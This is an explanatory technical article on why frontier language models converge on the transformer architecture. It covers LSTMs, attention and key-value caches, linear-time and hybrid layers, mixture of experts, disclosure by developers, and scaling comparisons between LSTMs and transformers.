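# Why frontier AI models share the transformer architecture and come from few developers: causes, economics and lock-in risks

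## How neural networks were built before 2017 and how a transformer works

Frontier AI models are neural networks with abilities at or near the best available at the time. Nearly all frontier language models with a published design contain the same pattern of operations, the transformer, which eight researchers working at Google described in 2017. A handful of companies train the strongest language models. Ten years ago, network designs varied more, and engineers picked one kind of network for photographs and another for speech or text.

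The similarity among frontier models matters for what it costs to enter the field and whether newcomers or new designs can still displace the leaders. It also matters for safety, because systems with a common design or origin may fail in the same way at the same time. Much of the argument about causes depends on what a transformer does differently from earlier networks, which takes some technical terms to explain.

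### Basic terms

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. The weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in those operations. In *Language Models*, Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) compare a network to a box covered in knobs. The architecture is the number of knobs, their arrangement and what each one affects, and the weights are the positions the knobs are turned to during training. Two models with the same architecture can therefore have entirely different weights.

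A model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). The model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers.

The loss measures how far a model's output is from the right answer. A language model predicts the next token, so its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes and repeats the process many times.

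Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict tokens across a large, general body of text. Nobody has to label this text, because the correct answer to each prediction is the token that comes next. Developers use the resulting base model to make many products or later models. They state training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or one multiplication. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) follows the usual convention and counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP. The larger of the two main models in the 2017 transformer paper took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train.

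### The designs in use around 2015

Every architecture is built on an assumption about its data. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images in 2015, slide a small grid of weights, perhaps three pixels by three, across a picture and use the same weights to compute a weighted sum at every position. This suits data such as photographs, in which neighbouring points are related and a pattern like a cat's ear means the same thing wherever it appears. Reusing the grid also keeps the number of weights small, since a three-by-three grid over a black-and-white picture has nine weights however large the picture is.

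Text and speech arrive in order and vary in length, so engineers mostly used recurrent networks for them. These read a sequence one step at a time and carry a fixed-size state from each step to the next, which assumes that whatever matters from the past will fit into that state. Simple recurrent networks were bad at retaining this information. Their training signal passes through a similar multiplication at every step, so over many steps it tends to shrink towards zero or explode. Hanada puts their usual memory at around ten steps.

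The LSTM, short for "long short-term memory", was the best-known repair. It dates from the 1990s and adds a second state, the cell, along with "gates" that control what enters and leaves it. At step t the network has the vector xₜ for the current token, and from the previous step it has the output hₜ₋₁ and the cell cₜ₋₁. It first computes a forget gate:

fₜ = σ(W xₜ + R hₜ₋₁ + b)

W, R and b hold weights, and the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An input gate iₜ and an output gate oₜ have the same form with weights of their own. So does a list of candidate new content, zₜ, except that the function tanh, which runs from −1 to 1, replaces σ. The step then ends with two updates, in which ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry:

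cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

An entry of the cell keeps 37% of its old content after 100 steps if its forget-gate value is 0.99, but only about 0.1% after ten steps if the value is 0.5. Training can therefore keep one entry nearly unchanged while letting another change quickly. According to Hanada, a well-trained LSTM can hold information for several hundred steps.

The equations also show the weakness of this design, which is that its steps must be computed in order. Every gate at step t uses hₜ₋₁, which depends on hₜ₋₂, so a computer cannot start step 300 until it has finished step 299, however many processors are free. The training signal then passes back through the same steps in reverse. Engineers could process many sequences in parallel, but memory limited how many long ones fit at once.

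For a while, the benefits outweighed this drawback. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) recounted in *LSTM* that LSTMs had advanced the best results in handwriting recognition, speech, language modelling, translation and even the prediction of proteins' local structure. They also compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each with one change, on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales. After 5,400 runs, no variant had significantly improved on the standard design. Recurrent networks had therefore already converged on a standard component about two years before the transformer appeared.

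Attention entered as an accessory to recurrent networks. The neural translation systems of 2014 typically used two of them: an encoder read the source sentence into a single vector, and a decoder wrote the translation from that vector. A sentence of fifty words had to fit into the same space as one of five. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected a bottleneck there. They kept the encoder's state at every source word and, for each new word of the translation, took a weighted average of all those states:

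cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here cᵢ is the average for the i-th word of the translation (unrelated to the LSTM's cell), hⱼ is the encoder's state at source word j, and the weights αᵢⱼ sum to one. A small extra network sets the weights by scoring how well each source position matches the decoder's current state.

They tested this on English-to-French translation using BLEU, an automatic score of how much a translation overlaps with a human reference. Among models trained on sentences of up to fifty words, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75. Perhaps more telling, a model with attention trained only on sentences of up to thirty words scored 21.50, beating the older design trained on up to fifty. The older design's scores also fell steeply as sentences grew longer, while those of the best attention model did not. Neural translation was not yet the clear winner. An established system that worked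 phrase by phrase still scored 33.30 on the full test set, and Bahdanau and colleagues matched it only on sentences without rare words.

Their model was still recurrent on both sides, so it had to process text word by word. Some groups tried convolution instead, and the survey *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) describes both convolutional and recurrent networks as crucial for turning one sequence into another. The convolutional translators ByteNet and ConvS2S could compute all positions in a sentence at once. But a convolution links only nearby words, so the number of operations needed to connect two words grew with the distance between them, which made long-range connections harder to learn.

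### Inside a transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept attention but dropped recurrence and convolution. Its transformer stacked six blocks in the encoder and six in the decoder, each with its own weights. Many later language models, including OpenAI's GPT series, use only the decoder half. Each block in such a model has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step.

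The attention step begins by multiplying each token's vector by three weight matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes the information that would be useful at this position, the key describes what a token has on offer, and the value is the content that passes along if the two match. The measure of a match is the dot product: multiply query and key entry by entry and add up the results. With all queries stacked into a matrix Q, all keys into K and all values into V, the whole step is

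Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

QKᵀ is a table of each query's score against each key, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so each row becomes positive weights that add up to one. The scores are divided by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax towards putting almost all the weight on one token, which makes the training signal nearly vanish.

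An example with three tokens, "the river bank", and invented numbers shows the arithmetic. If the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 2, 0), then d is 4 and √d is 2.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

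The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The output for "bank" is then

0.090 × (0, 0) + 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (2, 2) = (3.15, 0.49)

Suppose the first entry of a value stands for water and the second for money. The value of "bank" was split evenly between them, but the output leans heavily towards water because two thirds of it came from "river". In a trained model, the entries seldom have such clear meanings, and nobody assigns them by hand.

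A single set of weights can capture only a limited number of relations between words, so a transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. The smaller 2017 model had eight heads, each working on vectors of 64 numbers, and joined their outputs into one vector of 512.

Attention on its own also doesn't account for word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same averages. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each token's vector a pattern of numbers determined by the token's position. Many recent models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

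The feed-forward step handles each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward step transforms that information. In the 2017 model, this step expanded 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero and shrank the result back to 512. It had about 2.1 million weights in each block, compared with about 1 million for the attention step. Hanada points out that without the feed-forward step, a stack of attention layers would be close to a linear function, so stacking them would gain little.

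A residual connection around each of the two steps adds the step's input to its output, so that x becomes x + f(x). Each step then only has to correct the vector rather than rebuild it. The connection also gives the training signal a direct route down through the stack. An LSTM with its forget gate near 1 provides a similar route through time rather than through layers. A normalisation step keeps the numbers in a workable range. After the last block, a matrix turns the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

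### Training in parallel, generating one token at a time

A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to that token during training. Transformer decoders therefore use a mask that sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In the example, "the" can draw only on itself, "river" on "the" and itself, and "bank" on all three tokens.

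With the mask in place, the model can predict what follows "the", "the river" and "the river bank" in a single pass over "the river bank". It can process all positions in parallel during training because the text already contains the right answers and no position in a block needs another position's result from that block. The blocks must run in order, but their number is the same whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. Most of the computation is large matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. Transformers later outperformed LSTMs in measured comparisons.

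An attention layer also connects words directly, however far apart they are. In a recurrent network, information from the first word of a long passage can affect the last word only if it is preserved through every step in between.

To make these direct connections, the model has to score every pair of tokens. *What Does a Token Cost?* counts m(m + 1)/2 pairs for m tokens with a mask, which is about half a million pairs for 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for 10,000. Engineers call attention quadratic because ten times as much text produces about a hundred times as many pairs.

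Attention suited machine translation in 2017 because systems translated single sentences, and attention takes less work than recurrence on short sequences. The work in an attention layer grows as n²·d and the work in a recurrent layer as n·d², where n is the length of the sequence and d is the size of the vectors. With d at 512, attention needs about a tenth as much work as recurrence at 50 tokens, the same amount at 512, and ten times as much at 5,120. These are growth rates, so the actual break-even point depends on the implementation, but single sentences were well below it. Vaswani and colleagues foresaw trouble with very long inputs and suggested limiting attention to a neighbourhood around each token, though this would lengthen the routes between distant tokens. The work in the feed-forward step grows only in proportion to length, so that step can account for most of the work in short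 texts, but attention overtakes it as the text gets longer.

During generation, unlike in training, a transformer must work one token at a time, as an LSTM does, because it has to produce each token before it can use it to predict the next. A naive implementation would recompute the keys and values of all earlier tokens for each new one.

The key-value cache avoids this. For every layer, it stores the key and value of each token so far. These don't change as the text grows, because the mask stops later tokens from affecting earlier ones. Queries don't need to be stored, because each is used only at its own position. For a new token, the model computes one query, one key and one value, and adds the key and value to the cache. It then scores the query against all the stored keys, which gives one new row of the attention table, and uses that row to average the stored values.

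The cache saves computation but uses memory. In an illustrative model with 32 layers, where each layer stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each for every token, the cache holds 262,144 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token, or 52 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. An LSTM discards detail to keep its state the same size however long the text is. A transformer keeps a record of every token and has to go through all of it each time it adds another.

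### From translation to other kinds of data

The 2017 paper tested the transformer on translation and, in a smaller experiment, on parsing English sentences. In 2018 OpenAI's GPT used the decoder half to predict the next word, and Google's BERT used the encoder half to fill in hidden words. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web documents, and it could attempt tasks such as translation without separate training for them. In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token; *Hugging Carbon* (2026) still describes Vision Transformers as patch embeddings followed by transformer blocks. Also in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins with a network built largely around attention, and Google's Conformer combined attention with convolution to recognise speech. OpenAI's Whisper, a speech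 recogniser released in 2022, used an encoder and a decoder much like those of 2017. By August 2025 the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduced the transformer as the standard architecture for building large language models.

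## How alike the architectures of frontier models are

Engineers who agree on the transformer can still choose different components for it. Two surveys of overlapping sets of published language models reached conclusions that sound opposed. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traced 59 releases from 14 model families and put its findings under the heading "Diversification Rather Than Convergence in Attention Design". *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 140 architectures released between July 2023 and May 2026 and argued that the field is moving towards one common structure. Both conclusions are defensible because they describe the models at different levels of detail.

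### Four levels of convergence

Architectural convergence means that once-different designs have become more alike. Whether it has happened depends on the level at which the designs are compared. The examples in this table come from three Chinese developers: Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), DeepSeek, and Z.ai (the GLM series).

| Level | Question | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Do the models stack blocks that move information between tokens and then transform each token, with attention in at least some blocks? | Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 both do |
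| Type of layer | Which operation moves the information in each block, and how much of the feed-forward step runs for each token? | DeepSeek V4 has attention in all 61 layers, Kimi K3 in 24 of 93 |
| Detailed components | How do the layers store keys and values, represent word order and pass on residuals? | Kimi K3 has no position encoding, while most of its rivals have one |
| Training recipe | Which data did the developer use, and which training followed the general stage? | GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 differ only here |

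A model's training recipe is separate from its architecture, though people who call all frontier models "the same" often conflate the two. For example, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compared the published configuration files of GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 and found them byte-for-byte identical except for a software version field. Any difference in how the two models behave therefore comes from training.

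*LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of fact sheets on language models with published designs by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, includes a more drastic example. One team used the unmodified architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano to train a new model on 26.68 trillion tokens from its own mix of German and English data. The new model matches Nvidia's at three levels but has entirely different weights.

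### Layers with a fixed-size state

Current designs differ most in the type of layer they use. A linear-time layer replaces the growing key-value cache with a fixed-size state, so its total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

Linear attention is one way to do this. It drops the softmax, so that the weight of each earlier token is simply the dot product of its key with the current query:

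yₜ = v₁(k₁·qₜ) + v₂(k₂·qₜ) + … + vₜ(kₜ·qₜ)

The query is a common factor in every term and can come out of the sum:

yₜ = Sₜqₜ, where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Here vₜkₜᵀ is a table of every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. The layer adds this table to its state S and can then discard the key and the value. Ordinary attention can't do this, because the exponential in the softmax has to be computed separately for each pair of query and key. Practical versions of the layer usually apply another function to the queries and keys first. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The End of Transformers?*, a survey of alternatives to attention, that a poor choice of function weakens the model.

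A state with two rows and two columns can show how this works and where it goes wrong. Suppose the first token has key (1, 0) and value (4, 0), and the second has key (0, 1) and value (2, 2). The rows of the state are then (4, 2) and (0, 2), and a query of (1, 0) returns the first value, (4, 0). Then a third token arrives with the same key as the first, (1, 0), but a new value, (0, 3), as when an email moves a meeting to another time. Addition turns the rows into (4, 2) and (3, 2), so the same query returns (4, 3), the sum of the old and new times.

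The delta rule fixes this by looking up what the state currently returns for a key and writing only the correction:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The number βₜ, often between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction is applied. With βₜ at 1, the rows in the example become (0, 2) and (3, 2). A query of (1, 0) then returns (0, 3), the new time, and a query of (0, 1) still returns (2, 2).

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the linear attention in Kimi K3, adds a forget gate that slightly shrinks the old state before each correction, much like the one in an LSTM. SGLang, which develops software for running language models, describes KDA as a fixed-size state overwritten in place, with a separate gate for each channel. The newsletter writer codepointer says in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that each head's state is a table of 128 by 128 numbers. Kimi's model card lists 96 attention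 heads. If every KDA layer has that many, the 69 KDA layers together hold about 109 million numbers, or roughly 207 MiB at two bytes each, regardless of the text's length.

State-space layers come from control theory, where engineers describe a machine by a handful of changing quantities. Chen and colleagues write the update as

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

where xₜ is the input for the current token, h is the state and y is the output. A determines how much of the old state survives, B how the input enters it and C how the layer reads it out. Early versions used the same A, B and C for every token. Mamba, from 2023, computes them from the token itself, so the layer can keep a name and let a filler word pass. Mamba-2 simplified the update until it was close to linear attention with a forget gate, with x in the role of the value, B in that of the key and C in that of the query.

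All this resembles the recurrent networks of 2015, and these layers are recurrent. They avoid the old bottleneck because their gates depend on the current token and not on the previous output, and because the state enters each update only through multiplication and addition. Take two steps, h₁ = a₁h₀ + b₁ and h₂ = a₂h₁ + b₂. Together they give

h₂ = a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A processor can work out a₂a₁ and a₂b₁ + b₂ before it knows h₀. It can combine all neighbouring steps in pairs at the same time, then combine the pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 steps in ten rounds. An LSTM's equations don't combine this way.

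The state can still hold only a limited amount of information, and Chen and colleagues quantify the effect. Suppose a text contains N unrelated facts of b bits each, the state can hold B bits, and the question about one of the facts comes only at the end. If x = Nb/B is greater than 1, the model lacks on average at least b(1 − 1/x) bits of the answer. With 500 facts of 8 bits and a state of 1,000 bits, x is 4 and on average at least 6 of the 8 bits are missing. Better training can't remove this limit, although real text has much structure that a model can compress into its state.

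They also tested the limit on very small models. A model with a state of 64 numbers had to recall one of 128 stored pairs and got it wrong 99.4% of the time. Adding one attention layer eliminated the errors. This helps explain why developers who adopt linear-time layers nearly always keep some attention. The test doesn't show that attention makes better use of the same memory, because the model with attention had more memory in total.

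Models that mix the two are hybrids. Kimi K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers, with three KDA layers for every attention layer plus a final attention layer. Chen and colleagues classed 61 of their 140 architectures as hybrids. The median share of layers with attention to the whole text was one in six, and 57% of the hybrids had a share between one in twelve and one in four. This clustering is their main evidence that the field is converging, but they concede that the cost of serving long texts could explain it just as well. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has moved away from hybrids, however. It built a large one in early 2025 and then went back to full attention.

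### Attention over fewer or smaller entries

Other developers keep attention in every layer but reduce the computing resources it needs. The simplest method is a sliding window, in which a token attends only to the few hundred or few thousand tokens before it. Designers usually alternate several windowed layers with one global layer, which covers the whole text. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, has 50 windowed layers and 10 global ones.

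Sparse attention selects tokens by content. In the version DeepSeek introduced, a small network called an indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, the layer selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and ordinary softmax attention runs on those alone. At 262,144 tokens, the computationally heavy softmax step covers one token in 128. Unselected tokens contribute nothing to that query, so the quality of the answer depends on the indexer. They stay in the cache because a later query may need them.

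Sparse attention therefore saves computation but doesn't reduce storage, and can even increase it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps K3's 69 KDA layers and uses sparse attention in the other 24 (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). The cache grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token. The extra 6 KiB equals 128 two-byte numbers in each of the 24 layers, about what the indexer would need to store its own keys.

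Two other methods shrink the cache directly. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. In multi-head latent attention, the layer stores one short vector per token, and each head derives its own keys and values from it. In Kimi K3 this vector has 512 numbers. DeepSeek V4 also compresses the cache across neighbouring tokens, so that one entry can represent a group of them.

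### Experts and loops

These changes all affect how information moves between tokens, while mixture of experts changes the feed-forward step. It replaces the single feed-forward network in a standard block with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the block runs the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in nearly every block and runs 16 of them per token, plus two that always run. Of its 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion, or 3.7%, are active for any one token. This again saves computation rather than memory, since the hardware has to keep all the experts in memory.

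Looped models run some of the same weights more than once. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai presented in November 2026, has 78 layers. The first 26 run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once, so each token passes through the equivalent of 106 layers. Looping adds depth without adding weights, but each pass normally produces its own keys and values. Nvidia's looped model with 4 billion parameters has 36 distinct blocks but has to cache keys and values for 56. GLM-5.4 avoids most of this extra caching because its second pass reuses the keys and values selected on the first, along with a fresh window of 128 tokens.

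### What the differences mean for memory

How much this matters depends on the length of the text. Raschka's fact sheets give the cache size per token in KiB, and dividing that number by four gives the total in GiB at 262,144 tokens, the longest text that many of these models accept.

| Model | Layers that move information between tokens | Cache per token | Cache at 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
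| Tencent's 295-billion-parameter model | 80 attention | 320 KiB | 80 GiB |
| GLM-5.4 | 78 sparse attention, 28 of them run twice | 93 KiB (estimate) | 23 GiB |
| Kimi K3 | 24 attention, 69 KDA | 27 KiB | 6.8 GiB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12 attention, 48 Mamba-2 | 12 KiB | 3 GiB |
| DeepSeek V4, larger version | 61 compressed attention | 9.6 KiB | 2.4 GiB |

Tencent's model needs 80 GiB to serve one conversation, which is about the entire memory of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor. Nemotron 3 Ultra needs 3 GiB for the same text, although it has nearly twice as many parameters. Only part of the gap comes from Nemotron's Mamba-2 layers. Tencent's model has 6.7 times as many attention layers, and each stores 4 KiB per token, compared with 1 KiB in Nemotron.

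These figures leave out the fixed states of KDA and Mamba-2, which are small next to a cache of this length. For Kimi K3, Chen and colleagues' figures work out at 24 KiB per token, while Raschka has 27. For models with sliding windows, multiplying the listed figure by the context length greatly overstates the cache. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 is listed at 217.5 KiB per token, which would come to 54 GiB, but 195 KiB of that belongs to layers that keep only the last 128 tokens. The other layers, whose cache keeps growing, add 22.5 KiB per token, or 5.6 GiB in total.

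DeepSeek V4 counts against the idea that cost will push every developer towards hybrids. Chen and colleagues considered whether developers might compress the cache instead of using linear-time layers, and answered that latent attention still needed about ten times as much memory per token as hybrids did. But DeepSeek V4 has attention in every layer, and the part of its cache that grows with context length is smaller than that of either Nemotron 3 Ultra or Kimi K3. It shrinks the cache by merging tokens, which may weaken its exact recall, but hybrids have no clear advantage on memory alone.

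### Which of these models are transformers

A transformer, as defined in 2017, has attention in every block. DeepSeek V4 fits this definition because its layers still compute queries, keys and softmax weights, and only the stored entries are smaller. GLM-5.4 also fits, because a block that runs twice still contains attention.

How to classify Kimi K3 depends on what counts as attention. Moonshot calls KDA a kind of attention, and by that definition K3 uses attention throughout. But a KDA layer can't look back at an individual token, the ability that originally distinguished attention from recurrence. If attention requires that ability, three quarters of K3 is a recurrent network. Nemotron 3 Ultra is further from a standard transformer, since 48 of its 108 layers are Mamba-2, 48 are mixture-of-experts feed-forward layers and 12 are attention. "Hybrid" is a more informative label for both models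 than "transformer".

Text diffusion models, by contrast, use a familiar network but generate text in a new way. In training, the developer hides a random share of the tokens and the network learns to fill in all the gaps at once. To write, the model starts with a fully hidden passage, fills every gap, hides its least certain guesses again and repeats. LLaDA, which researchers at Renmin University of China and Ant Group described in 2025, does this with an 8-billion-parameter transformer that lacks the mask over later positions, so the usual key-value cache doesn't work without changes. LLaDA belongs to the transformer family, but its training recipe has little in common with GPT's.

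How uniform the field looks depends heavily on which meaning one picks. Raschka's gallery, as it stood on 27 November 2026, had 93 entries dated 2026. Sorted by their layers, they come out like this:

| Meaning of "transformer" | Entries that fit |
|---|---|
| Every layer attends to the whole preceding text | 19 of 93 (20%) |
| Every block has attention, including windowed, sparse and compressed forms | 65 of 93 (70%) |
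| At least some blocks have attention | 93 of 93 (100%) |

The 28 entries that fit only the loosest meaning are hybrids. In 24 of them the other layers are linear attention or Mamba, and in four they are short convolutions, which mix a few neighbouring tokens. Every entry uses attention. That fits a remark in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) that the attention-free designs Mamba, Hyena and RWKV have remained relatively small, at under 15 billion parameters.

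The same paper also uses "hybrid" more broadly, for any model that mixes full attention with a mechanism that needs less computation, which includes Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. At least 58 of the 93 entries would be hybrids under this definition, about twice as many as under the narrower one. Published shares of hybrids are hard to compare because the definitions vary.

The gallery is also one editor's selection, and its 93 entries aren't all independent. Two of the hybrids are later versions of Kimi K3, and another is a fine-tuned copy of an Alibaba model that has its own entry. Many entries are small models that aren't at the frontier. Among the 13 with at least a trillion parameters, five are hybrids, but they come from only two model families, Kimi K3 and Ling. The 70% is therefore a rough figure, though none of this affects the bottom row of the table much.

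Mixture of experts is more common than any one type of attention. It appears in 71 of the 93 entries, including every one with more than 33 billion parameters.

Developers also copy each other's components quickly. DeepSeek's sparse attention has appeared in models from Z.ai, Tencent, Baidu, Mistral and Moonshot. Moonshot's KDA has appeared in models from Z.ai and the Korean company Upstage, and in the Ling series. Raschka notes that Kimi K3 added only one component to Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear, and that this component, a compressed form of mixture of experts, is essentially the one in Nemotron 3 Ultra. Yet developers combine the shared components differently, sometimes even within the same company. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026 with KDA in three quarters of its layers, and three months later presented GLM-5.4 without KDA. This variation could explain why Tan and colleagues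 find diversification.

On 25 July 2025, Fichtl and colleagues checked a public leaderboard based on users' votes and found that no model in the top ten was known to be a hybrid or to avoid the quadratic cost of attention. One hybrid, MiniMax-Text-01, made the top twenty. They concluded that designs without quadratic attention would not compete at the frontier for the foreseeable future, though they thought frontier models might begin to adopt hybrid elements. Both expectations have held up reasonably well so far. Kimi K3, which Raschka described at its release as by far the biggest open-weight model, is a hybrid, but its 24 attention layers still compare every pair of tokens.

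### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

The qualifier "known to be" in that finding is important because the gallery can only cover models with published designs. Its 2026 entries include five Gemma 4 models from Google, but no Gemini, GPT or Claude models.

The three companies have mostly confirmed that their models are transformers and disclosed little else about the architecture. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI called GPT-4 a "Transformer-style model" and declined to give further architectural details, including its size, citing competition and safety. Anthropic said in its 2023 model card for Claude 2 that its models use a transformer architecture. Google gave slightly more detail in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, describing the models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers. All of these statements predate the current flagships. In ordinary use, "transformer" could also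 describe any of the 93 models in the gallery, so a company could accurately apply it to something like Kimi K3.

OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4, both open-weight models, combine full attention with sliding windows. This suggests that the two companies know the method well and find it good enough to publish. Their flagships may also use it, but this doesn't prove that they do. The length of text a model accepts doesn't show which attention method it uses either. Inkling (a model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab that alternates windowed and global attention), Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 all accept about a million tokens, using three different methods.

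Companies that usually publish their designs sometimes withhold details too. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, in July 2026 without saying how its attention layers were arranged. Before any disclosure, Chen and colleagues predicted that between a twelfth and about a quarter of its layers would attend to the whole text. Tan and colleagues mark such details as undisclosed rather than guessing.

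The evidence that frontier models share the transformer family is therefore good for open-weight models, but for closed models it consists of short, ageing statements. A closed flagship without attention would be surprising, because nobody has published a large competitive model without it. There is no public evidence on whether any closed flagship contains linear-time layers or runs some of its layers twice.

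## Why transformers displaced recurrent networks

The LSTM was the standard network for text in 2015, and by about 2020 the transformer had taken its place in nearly all leading language models. The usual explanation is that the better design won. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Transformers can process a whole text in parallel during training, and LSTMs can't.
2. Transformers improve more than LSTMs when developers add training compute.
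3. Training compute grew enormously.
4. Therefore transformers overtook LSTMs.

There is no serious dispute that compute grew. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts the increase between 2014 and 2023 at roughly a million-fold. The claims about parallel training and added compute need more care. The conclusion also applies only to LSTMs. Newer recurrent designs share some of the transformer's advantages, so their failure to replace it needs a separate explanation.

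### Parallel training

LSTMs have to process a text step by step during training, but only older recurrent networks have this limitation. Fichtl and colleagues compared eleven ways of moving information along a sequence and listed only the classical recurrent network as unable to train in parallel. RWKV-4, a recurrent language model from 2023, is a borderline case because it processes many texts at once but still goes through each in order.

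Modern recurrent layers can also match attention's training speed in practice. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, with Gated DeltaNet, a linear-time recurrent layer that combines the delta rule with a forget gate. The resulting 7-billion-parameter hybrid trained slightly faster than the original in early speed tests.

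Parallel training shortens training time without reducing the amount of computation. Two networks may need the same number of FLOP, yet one takes far longer to train because most of its processors sit idle. Comparisons based on FLOP therefore miss part of why developers found LSTMs unattractive.

### Constant factors and steeper slopes

Researchers often express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss. This factor may be the same at every scale, in which case a design with a gain of 5 needs a fifth of the old design's compute whether the model is small or large.

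A new design's advantage over an old one may also grow with scale. In most experiments, the loss approaches a floor as compute increases, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to C^−α, where C is training compute and α is the scaling exponent. If the new design has a larger exponent, its lead widens with every increase in compute.

The table below compares the two cases using invented numbers. In the last column, the two designs are equal at 10¹⁵ FLOP, with an exponent of 0.06 for the old design and 0.09 for the new one.

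| Compute used by the new design | Old design needs, with a constant gain of 5 | Old design needs, with a smaller exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 5 × 10²¹ | 10²⁴ |

Because the old design has a smaller exponent, it goes from needing the same compute as the new one to needing a thousand times as much as scale increases. A researcher who compared the two only at 10¹⁵ FLOP would see no difference.

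### The measured gap between LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both kinds of network to see which case applied. Their transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and their LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. All the models trained on the same web text in 128-token passages, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They used standard single-layer LSTMs and scaled them only in width, but scaled the transformers in both width and depth.

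They took 1.9 as the floor, because some of any text is unpredictable, and fitted a line to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At these values, an LSTM needs about 24 times the compute to match the improvement a transformer gets from ten times the compute.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of about 4.4. (An earlier version of the paper gave ratios of 6.28 and 26.) These models are weak by current standards, since a loss of 4.4 corresponds to a probability of about 1.2% for the correct token. Even so, the ratio more than tripled within the range of the experiments, so the transformer's advantage was not a constant factor.

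Transformers have changed since 2017, so the team also trained a "retro" version with older choices for the feed-forward function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. Together, the four newer components reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly all of the change in slope therefore came with the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

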